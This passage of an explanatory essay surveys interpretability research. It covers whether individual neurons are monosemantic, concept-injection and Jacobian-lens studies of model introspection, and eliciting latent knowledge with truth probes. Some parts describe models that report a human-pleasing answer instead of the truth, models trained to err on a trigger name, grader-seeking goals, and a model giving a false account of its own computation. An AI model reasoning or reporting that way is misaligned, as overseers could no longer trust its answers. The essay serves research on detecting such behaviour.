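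Part of the case concerns InceptionV1, in which almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense to the researchers who first studied it. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, the smaller versions should pack more unrelated features into each neuron, but Cammarata reports that their neurons cover broader concepts instead. One neuron might respond to all cars, where a larger network would have separate neurons for different kinds.

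Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread over several neurons for dogs. He and his colleagues had assumed that later neurons recovered the car from that combination, but he now says that no later neuron reads it. The neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

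The main evidence for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of its neuron poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. By contrast, OpenAI's 2023 project counted about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable on its most generous measure.

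The two figures measure different things. They come from different models and labelling tools, and the newer one counts each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. A neuron that responds to one topic when positive and an unrelated one when negative would look polysemantic as a whole, but each of its poles responds to only one topic. The difference between the figures is so large that some of it is probably real, but finding out how much would require applying both methods to the same model.

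### Offshoots and thresholds

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends from what it already detects to something related, and then from there to something else. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined two unrelated patterns. Under superposition, by contrast, features share a neuron because they don't interfere with each other, and they need not be otherwise related.

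How many neurons have one job depends on where we decide these extensions stop. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates, more weakly, for other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the period. Suppose its activation is 10 for the Titanic, 3 for other voyages and 1 for steam engines (the numbers are invented). The neuron has one job if we ignore activations below half the maximum, but three if we include everything down to a tenth, unless we count "sea travel in the age of steam" as one thing. The logic gates presented the same difficulty, since changing the cutoff turned a NAND into a NOR.

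Researchers also have to choose whether to measure activations by percentile or as a fraction of the strongest one. The labelling tool affects the results too. Cammarata's tool looked only at the text before each token, so it missed that some apparently unrelated activations of the Titanic neuron predicted that the next word would be "boat". Counting only strong activations, he finds that about 97 per cent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, though his samples were small. He says that the percentages are only a rough guide and that why things share a neuron matters more.

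An ingenious labeller may be able to connect almost anything, just as most people could invent a link between chemistry and software if they had to. One way to check for this is to include fakes. For *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a language model for Tamil, AI agents labelled 120 neurons from each of several models without knowing which examples were genuine. The set included 96 fakes, whose passages came from different neurons chosen at random, and the agents found a common function in none of them. So automated labellers don't find a single function in every set of passages. However, the fakes mixed many neurons. A harder test would combine passages from just two unrelated neurons and measure how often a labeller explains one as an offshoot of the other.

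### The companion paper and the replies

In November, Cammarata and four colleagues published tests on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its groups of neurons, called experts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9 per cent. This matters because the strongest activations are also the easiest to describe. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others, judging by which neurons drove them and which used their output. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

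They also tested written descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, another AI model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In another test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. AI agents could write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

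In a critical reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. In the model that Goodfire tested, Tigges and colleagues had left one group of active neurons, the shared expert, untouched. With all the active neurons included, inneratom-ai puts that model's share at 12 per cent. These results show that even if every neuron were labelled, a reader could have to combine hundreds of thousands of labels for every token. They don't contradict the claim that individual neurons have one main function, which inneratom-ai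 plans to test separately.

Other researchers were more dismissive of the original essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that we understand less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the leading models.

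### What a neuron stands for

Everyone in this dispute can download Qwen3-32B and read all its weights and activations, so two people can have the same numbers and still disagree about whether a neuron stands for one thing.

The disagreement is partly about what "stands for" means. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that fires both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the evangelist John. Someone who labels neurons by the passages that activate them would struggle to connect the two, and an automated description of the neuron did not mention the name John. But in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the token "John", so it has a single function when judged by its output. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per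 cent of the cases they sampled.

So the same neuron can be polysemantic judged by what activates it and have a single meaning judged by its output. Both descriptions are correct, so a percentage of "interpretable neurons" means little unless we know which one it is based on. The output seems the better guide to what the model uses a neuron for, since later layers receive nothing else from it. What activates the neuron matters more to someone who wants to use it to detect when the model is processing a certain topic.

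Superposition itself, though, makes predictions that could turn out to be false. If Cammarata is right, shrinking a language model should make its neurons broader, as he reports for InceptionV1, and should not fill them with unrelated features. Later layers should also rarely recover a feature from a combination of neurons that individually stand for other things. His evidence on both points comes mainly from image models, and finding no such combination in one circuit doesn't show that language models have none.

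### A test that could decide it

A useful test would fix the thresholds in advance and measure how well descriptions predict activations on texts the labeller has never seen. These texts should include near misses, such as passages about Utah for a neuron labelled "Colorado". Random texts are too easy to tell apart from passages about Colorado, so they might not show whether the neuron also fires for Utah. Near misses would also check whether a description is both necessary and sufficient, as Gao requires.

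Descriptions can easily be too broad. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examines the tokens on which two autoencoder features are both active. In one case, the written rule for these tokens was "farming terms", but the feature that best matched everything the rule accepted represented everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, suggests testing descriptions on gibberish, on attempts to get round a model's safety rules, and on patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt in front of it. These cases matter because developers want to anticipate behaviour that they have not seen before. The essay also proposes a simple standard, which is that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

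The most demanding version would apply Bushnaq's measure to neurons. Researchers would replace the activations of a whole layer, and then of several layers, with values predicted from the neurons' descriptions, and calculate how much training compute the resulting loss of performance represents. This is a harder test than replacing one neuron's activations, because small errors in many descriptions could add up to a large one. If the model still worked nearly as well, that would be strong evidence that the descriptions captured what its neurons do. Running the same test on autoencoder features would show whether replacing neurons or features loses less performance.

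In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons detect harmful text better than keyword searches do, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had a similar weakness in Google DeepMind's tests. But using neurons requires no labelled examples, which is useful when nobody has any of the behaviour in question.

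### From labels to an algorithm

If every neuron in a model had an accurate label, researchers would know when each neuron fires and what it contributes, but they would still need to learn how these steps fit together into an algorithm. Alex could compare the puzzle network with MD5, a published algorithm. There is no published algorithm for answering a legal question or choosing the next line of a poem, so researchers would have to work out the model's algorithm from the labels and the connections between neurons.

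This step can be hard even in a tiny network. Formulas for several neurons in the 432-parameter network did not explain the network as a whole. This also explains how Cammarata can report that 90 per cent of poles have one main function while Hilton, who is measuring something different, puts our understanding at less than 0.01 per cent.

Sometimes a few neurons account for a behaviour. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery* describes six neurons, spread over six layers, that matter when the next word should be "an". Removing them changed the model's predictions drastically, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. KL divergence measures how far one set of predicted probabilities departs from another, and is 0 when they are identical. When the researchers instead kept these six neurons and four others that are always active, and removed the rest of the neurons in the same layers, the median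 divergence was only 0.053, so the ten neurons were nearly sufficient.

But choosing between "a" and "an" is a narrow task, and knowledge of facts seems to be spread across more neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually keeps getting a fact right until researchers change a large number of its neurons. Most of these neurons stand for related concepts, so a reader could recognise them as relevant. To know the algorithm, the reader would also have to work out how the model combines them to reach the answer. Cammarata considers it an open question how important combinations of neurons are.

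## What a model can report about its own activations

To find out what a neuron represents, researchers collect texts, propose a label and test it. Asking the model would be much quicker, but its answers are informative about its activations only if they depend on those activations in the right way.

A model always runs on its own weights and activations. It may also report on an activation, if that activation leads, within the same run, to words that correctly describe it. Or it could investigate its weights and activations from outside with tools, as a developer would. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) explain the difference between running and reporting with an example from programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions.

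### Adding 36 and 59

In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the total from approximate sizes and gets about 92. The other uses only the last digits and relies on what is in effect a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combines the two results and answers 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

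When the researchers asked the model how it had got this answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Neither of the paths they had traced carries a 1. The mismatch isn't very surprising, because the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but learned to add through whatever changes to its weights reduced its errors, and nothing in training required the explanation to match the method.

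The model used the two paths but did not report them. Lindsey's team could describe them because they had studied the model from outside, and Haiku might have done the same with their recordings and tools. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues compare the model's mistake to well-documented mistakes that people make about themselves. In experiments on choice blindness, for example, people give reasons for a choice they never made.

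### Putting a concept into the activations

One wrong explanation doesn't show that models can never report an internal state. The difficulty in testing this is that researchers don't usually know what the correct report would be. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got round this by adding a known concept to a model's activations and asking whether the model noticed. The method, called concept injection, has three steps:

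1. Choose a word, such as "bread". Record the activations of one layer just before the model responds to "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average activations for the same request about other words. The difference is a list of numbers that stands for bread.
2. Explain to the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into it on some trials. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
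3. On some trials, multiply the list by a chosen strength and add it to the residual stream while the model answers.

A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, claimed to notice an injected thought before mentioning the word, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials when the injection was at the best strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's released models never falsely claimed to notice one.

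In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. In another, it denied detecting a thought, used the word "amphitheaters" out of place, and only then reported a thought. Strong injections made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. The model did much worse when Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and simply asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Only 2 of 50 answers then suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

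Lindsey proposes four conditions that a report must meet to count as introspective:

- The report must be accurate. Models sometimes claim knowledge they don't have.
- It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer because its training data included that description fails this condition.
- The dependence must be internal. A model that reads its own strange answers and concludes that something is wrong with it is doing what any reader could do.
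- The model must represent the state as a state of its own before putting it into words. Suppose an injection makes a model likely to say "love". If someone asks what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" without having recognised anything about itself.

The last condition is the hardest to test. Lindsey asked a yes-or-no question because a tendency to say "bread" does not by itself favour "yes" over "no". As a check, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the rate of "yes" answers did not rise. Lindsey accepts that this evidence is indirect, and that the model may have invented details such as a thought feeling "overly intense".

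In another experiment, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's earlier reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected "bread" into the activations before the word, the model accepted it as intentional. Its answer evidently depended on its earlier activations as well as the text. But Lindsey had chosen the word, so a report can depend on an internal state and still be false.

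### Noticing an injection and naming it

The 20 per cent figure may reflect how models answer by default more than what they can detect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. A language model stores some of the results of processing earlier text so that it can reuse them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept only while the model was processing a first exchange and stopped before asking about it, so the model could detect the injection only through these stored results.

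When asked a plain question, the model had a 0.2 per cent probability of answering "yes" without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states and summarised Lindsey's findings. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9 per cent with an injection, but only to 0.8 per cent without one.

Other results make it doubtful that the document taught the model where to look. Detection worked about as well when the question wrongly stated that the researchers had altered the weights. Accuracy was highest, at 84 per cent (guessing would give 50), when meaningless filler text preceded a vague question about whether any concept seemed salient. In a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent.

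The researchers also used the logit lens on the model's intermediate layers, which decodes the activations of an earlier layer as if they came from the last one. After an injection, the reading for "yes" approached 100 per cent around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Someone using the logit lens could see signs of detection that did not appear in the model's answer.

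The model could sometimes identify which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Under one prompt, it was right about "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time and about "death" 89 per cent of the time, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

Noticing an injection and naming it seem to be largely separate abilities. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) traced both in Gemma 3 27B. Hundreds of thousands of features in the layers just after the injection each respond weakly to a disturbance in some direction. Together they suppress a group of "gate" features, which otherwise push the model towards answering "no". Resetting these gates to their normal levels during injections cut detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When the researchers began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought and left it to name the concept, resetting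 the gates reduced its success only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent.

Other experiments that Macar and colleagues describe support the same conclusion. Lederman and Mahowald found that a model can correctly detect that something has disturbed its activations but misidentify it by making up a concept.

Models gain the ability to detect a thought in the later stages of training. Before then, Gemma claimed to detect one about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not it was there. In another model, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Some of this later training also seems to teach models to deny having internal states. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma's activations, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Adding a single trained list of numbers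 to the activations raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points, with no false alarms.

### Whether the model detects the injection itself

In Lindsey's test, every injection altered the model's activations and also made them unusual. Singh and colleagues argue that a model could do well in this test by responding only to the unusualness. They added trials in which they injected nothing, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept.

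Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when choosing between an injected thought and no intervention, but both labelled many manipulated prompts as injected thoughts. When Singh and colleagues added a third option, manipulated text, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Llama performed close to chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

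The gates in Gemma fit this explanation fairly well, because they respond to disturbances in many different directions. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could output "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. This rule would correctly detect many injections without representing anything about a thought. Gemma's mechanism is more complicated, but complexity alone doesn't show that Gemma represents its own states.

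The objection does not settle what Claude can do. Singh and colleagues could not run their test on it, because outsiders have no access to its activations. Lindsey found that Claude models could copy a sentence word for word while naming a concept injected over it, so they were not simply mistaking the injection for text. Running the three-way test on Claude would be a useful next step.

Singh and colleagues found a simpler problem in a different kind of experiment, in which other researchers had calculated labels from a model's activations while it read sentences about good and bad behaviour. They then showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. A simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the model or better, so the model's success need not have come from knowledge of its own activations. When Singh and colleagues based the labels on an arbitrary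 direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did hardly better than always giving the most common label.

### Comparing self-knowledge with knowledge of other models

If a model has special access to its own states, it should be able to report something about itself that a similar model can't. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song and Mahowald, 2025) tested this with grammar and word prediction. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so researchers can directly compare the probabilities it gives "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". They can also ask it which sentence is grammatical. Song and Mahowald compared the answers of 21 open models with their measured probabilities. They found no sign that a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than another model with nearly identical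 knowledge of language could.

This is a stricter standard than accuracy. Two models trained on similar text will agree about most sentences, so either could describe the other's preferences fairly well by answering for itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, cites a similar result for temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each word. Models judged their own temperature no more accurately than they judged other models' temperatures.

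In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than a different model trained on the same information about that behaviour. The advantage disappeared for some kinds of behaviour, including whether a hint would influence the model's answer. The models also had trouble predicting properties of long answers. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may make these predictions by simulating its own answer, which would be difficult for a long one. If so, the model doesn't need a description of its internal states, because it can compute the answer as usual and use the result as its prediction.

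*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gives the clearest evidence that a model has an advantage in explaining itself. The researchers trained "explainer" models to answer three kinds of question about a target model's internal workings, including what its features represent. Copies of the target explained it better than other models did, even more capable ones, and needed only a small amount of training to do so.

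These explainers are more like the investigator than like a model reporting on its current run. The trained copy is no longer quite the same model as its target, and it can describe the target's features without having just used them. Its advantage probably comes from representing information in the same way as the target. Consistent with this, the more similar two models were, the better one could explain the other's features. A developer can still use this advantage by training a copy of a model to help interpret it.

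### The Jacobian lens

None of these experiments identifies in advance which activations a model could put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced a method for doing this, the Jacobian lens, and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Let h_ℓ,t be the residual stream in layer ℓ at token t. If we change one of its numbers very slightly, the change passes through the later layers and alters the final residual stream, at this token and at later ones. The table that gives the size of each such effect is called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues calculated it for 1,000 texts and took the average:

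J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over all texts, all tokens t and all t′ ≥ t.

To read an activation h_ℓ, they calculate

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

The average Jacobian J_ℓ replaces the remaining layers, and the function norm rescales the result. W_U, the matrix the model normally uses on its final activations, then produces a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each token therefore has its own direction in the activations of each layer, given by a row of W_U J_ℓ. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix.

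Suppose a residual stream has only two numbers, and the directions are (2, −1) for "spider" and (0.5, 1) for "ant". For the activation (3, 1), ignoring the rescaling, "spider" scores 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 and "ant" scores 0.5 × 3 + 1 = 2.5. The lens would rank "spider" higher, even if the model wasn't about to output either word. Averaging over many texts picks out what an activation generally disposes the model to say at some point, and gives less weight to its effect in any single text.

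Gurnee and colleagues found that about 25 of these directions are typically active at once in the middle layers. They define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built by adding up a small number of these directions. Activations vary from one token to another, and the J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of that variance beyond what random directions would account for.

### What the J-space is needed for

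This small part has a large effect on what the model reports. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "soccer" before the model answered. They then swapped the amounts of "soccer" and "rugby" in the activations and changed nothing else, and the model named rugby. In a stricter test, they split the full representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space, about 6 to 7 per cent of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the small part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers on 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest had this effect on only 5 per cent of trials, and on none when the researchers stopped the change from re-entering the J-space.

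They also repeated Lindsey's experiment using directions from the lens, and the model reported the injected concept on most trials. Some attention heads, which move information between tokens, are especially good at carrying the contents of the J-space. Removing the top 1 per cent of them cut the reporting rate from 54 to 9 per cent, while removing random heads did not reduce it.

The model uses the same representations to reason. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to work out that the animal is a spider. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such problems, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.5. While Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's reading in successive layers.

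Much of the model's other computation does not use the J-space. In one experiment the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
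| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The model must have used information about the language in all five tasks, but changing the copy in the J-space affected only its explicit answers and the reasoning that depended on them.

An experiment with line lengths shows even more clearly that a model can use information without having it ready to report. Claude can continue a text and break its lines at the right width, which requires tracking the number of characters. While it does this, no numbers appear in the lens. If someone asks how long the line is, numbers appear and Claude answers "46". Replacing the forties with sixties changes the answer to "65", but the same replacement doesn't move the line breaks when Claude is just continuing the text. So the model can make the count reportable when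 a question requires it.

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space more broadly, by removing the ten most active directions at every token in a range of layers, excluding directions for words the model was about to output. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still write fluently, answer multiple-choice questions, classify the sentiment of a text and find answers in a passage. Its accuracy on problems with an unspoken intermediate step fell to nearly zero under the strongest suppression. Its translations, summaries and sonnets became much worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

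Suppression also made the model's descriptions of its own experience more detached and mechanical. But it had the same effect on the model's descriptions of another person's feelings, so the change is not specific to self-reports. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has any experience.

### Nanda's assessment

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reviewed this work for the same collection of commentaries and repeated several of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda regards the experiments as strong evidence that language models have a working memory, which holds intermediate results for many parts of the model to use. Such a memory makes sense in principle, because a model must store the result of each step somewhere when it solves a problem with several steps, and its layers pass information to one another through the residual stream.

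The swaps persuaded Nanda more than the readings did, because in Claude, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer. When a model has to name the capital of the country that makes champagne, the intermediate concept is "France" and the answer is "Paris". If the model got "Paris" by combining a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital, without working out "France" as a separate step, the two swaps should work about equally well in the same layers. In Qwen, they were about equally effective on some prompts, so the evidence there is less clear.

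Nanda thinks the lens only approximates this memory. It can name a concept only if the concept corresponds to a single token, and averaging over texts makes its directions noisy, so it will miss some of what the model is keeping track of and sometimes show concepts that aren't there. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge similar limits. The lens shows "prompt injection" as two separate words, and some readings make no sense to them. It also shows little in the first third of the layers, and they can't tell whether this is because nothing reportable is there. A list of active words also leaves out how the concepts relate to one another. Nanda therefore recommends the lens for coming up with hypotheses about a model, including about hidden objectives, and trusts it less for confirming them.

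Even a perfect lens would mainly show what information the model is keeping track of. Nanda does not expect it to reveal much about how the model computes that information. When the readings go from 21 to 42, we learn that the model has doubled something, but not how. Nanda's team found one possible exception. On ambiguous sentences, the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean", and reducing them made the model worse at working out the context. These tokens may represent a procedure the model is about to carry out, though Nanda calls the results preliminary.

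### How much of its state a model can report

The 10 per cent figure is a share of variance, so it doesn't mean that a model can report a tenth of what it represents. An important fact can account for less variance than grammar or bookkeeping does. The figure also describes a single moment. As the line lengths show, a question can bring new information into the J-space, so a model can report more over a series of questions than the J-space holds at any one time. Gurnee and colleagues have not found out what determines which information enters it.

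The capacity at any one moment is small. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six appeared in the readings at once, and only one or two in any single layer. Twenty-five active directions can therefore represent far fewer than 25 separate ideas.

Models also seem better able to report results than methods. The number 21 appears in the J-space while the model computes 49, and changing an intermediate concept changes the model's conclusion. Nobody has shown anything similar for the two paths by which Haiku adds 36 and 59. Dehaene and colleagues suggest that limited access to the J-space may explain such mistakes, but say the evidence is still thin. Researchers could test this by applying the lens while Claude adds, to see whether the rough total and the last digit appear. If they do, swapping them should show whether the model's explanation depends on them.

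Better prompts and training will probably lead models to report more, as the experiments on Qwen and Gemma suggest, but researchers will still need to check the reports independently. Lindsey had added the concept "bread" to the model's activations, and so could tell a correct report of it from an invented one. For a state that arose in training, researchers would have to compare the model's report with some other reading of its activations.

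## Looking for a model's goals and beliefs in its activations

Developers could train a second network to answer questions about a model's knowledge from its activations, instead of relying on the model's reports about itself. It is difficult to make sure that the answers are right when nobody can check them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes this problem using the example of a diamond in a vault.

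### The guarded diamond

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond with cameras, locks and robotic arms. Its predictor takes a proposed plan and predicts what the cameras will show, and the system chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the cameras, the video will still look fine. But a predictor good enough to foresee this has probably represented the theft somewhere in its activations.

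The developers can read all the activations, but they don't know which ones represent the diamond. So they train a second network, called a reporter, on cases where people know the answer. The reporter receives the activations and a question such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" At least two kinds of reporter would get every training case right. A direct translator finds the predictor's record of where the diamond is and puts it into words. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

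| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | People's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a photograph | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

The reporters differ only in the last row, where people get the answer wrong. If the developers leave such cases out of the training data, nothing in the data favours the translator. If they include some by mistake, the data favour the simulator.

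Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved versions of both points. They treat the world as a set of variables linked by cause and effect, and the system has its own probabilities for their values. An answer about a variable Y is truthful if it gives Y's real value. It is honest if it gives the value y that the system itself finds most probable:

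Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible value ŷ.

In training, the system earns a reward when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every optimal system will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favor one optimal system over another may produce either an honest system or one that simulates the evaluator.

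The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee of honesty, but training might still usually produce honest systems. It also covers only training that depends solely on the system's behaviour. Developers who can read the activations could judge reporters by how they work, for example by preferring the simpler of two. Christiano and colleagues considered this idea, but they pointed out that the predictor may represent the vault in terms so unlike ours that translating them takes more machinery than simulating a person does. Friedl and colleagues leave feedback from interpretability to future work, and they assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables.

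### Probes for truth

A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones is about the simplest possible reporter, and it has the same weakness. People can label only statements they know to be true or false, so the true statements in the training data are the same ones that well-informed people believe.

Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They took a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trained a probe p on the model's activations for the two to minimise

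[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident. If p gives "Paris is in France" 0.9 and "Paris is not in France" 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.01. A probe that tracked truth would have a low loss, since exactly one of the two statements is true.

Levinstein and Herrmann object in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that a probe can meet these conditions by tracking something that correlates with truth, such as what most people believe. They also found that probes that did well on plain factual sentences often failed on negated ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe tracks that property and has zero loss. When they added a character's opinion to each prompt, the method often found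 the opinion instead of the right answer.

Probes trained with labels have done better. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2024), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on prompts without Bob usually recovered the right answer from the middle layers, even when the model's output was wrong. The researchers could confirm this because they knew the right answers, which the diamond's owners would not know in the case with the photograph.

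### From numbers to "it believes" and "it wants"

Even a reliable truth probe would reveal only part of what developers want to know. The philosopher David Chalmers describes a more ambitious aim in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He calls it thought logging, and it would list a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, an 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

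Chalmers argues that a list of active concepts isn't enough to identify a system's goals and beliefs. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system can represent "there is a war" as something it believes, wants, or supposes for the sake of argument.

To turn the numbers into entries in the log, we would need a theory of what makes an internal state a belief or a goal with a particular content. Philosophers call this psychosemantics. According to Chalmers, most such theories rely on the information a state carries and the way the system uses it, as the tests for features do. On a use-based account, a system wants q, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring q about if its beliefs were true.

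Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and used a probe to find activations that carried information about which squares held black pieces. When they altered the activations for a square from black to white, the network's moves suited the altered board. Chalmers regards the two results together as a stronger case for a belief-like state than the probe alone would provide.

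Other cases are less clear. Researchers have edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it advises people who want to see the tower to fly there. But it doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Whether the model believes that the tower is in Rome depends on how much of the usual pattern of use a belief requires, and measuring its activations won't settle that.

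Goals are even harder to identify, because the same actions can serve different goals. A chatbot that adds chocolate to every recipe might have the goal of putting chocolate in recipes, or of getting high scores from a grader that it believes likes chocolate. The two goals would lead to different behavior if the chatbot learned that the grader also liked a particular style of poem, because only a chatbot seeking high scores would start writing in that style.

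Chalmers notes that probes don't obviously extend to goals, since researchers would need independent information about the goals to train them. He also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which would appear in the activations, from inactive ones, which are stored in the weights. Just as a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, a model could have a goal that doesn't appear in its activations until some situation activates it. There is no complete psychosemantic theory, but Chalmers thinks partial ones, limited to certain systems or attitudes, are probably possible.

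### Four teams and a hidden objective

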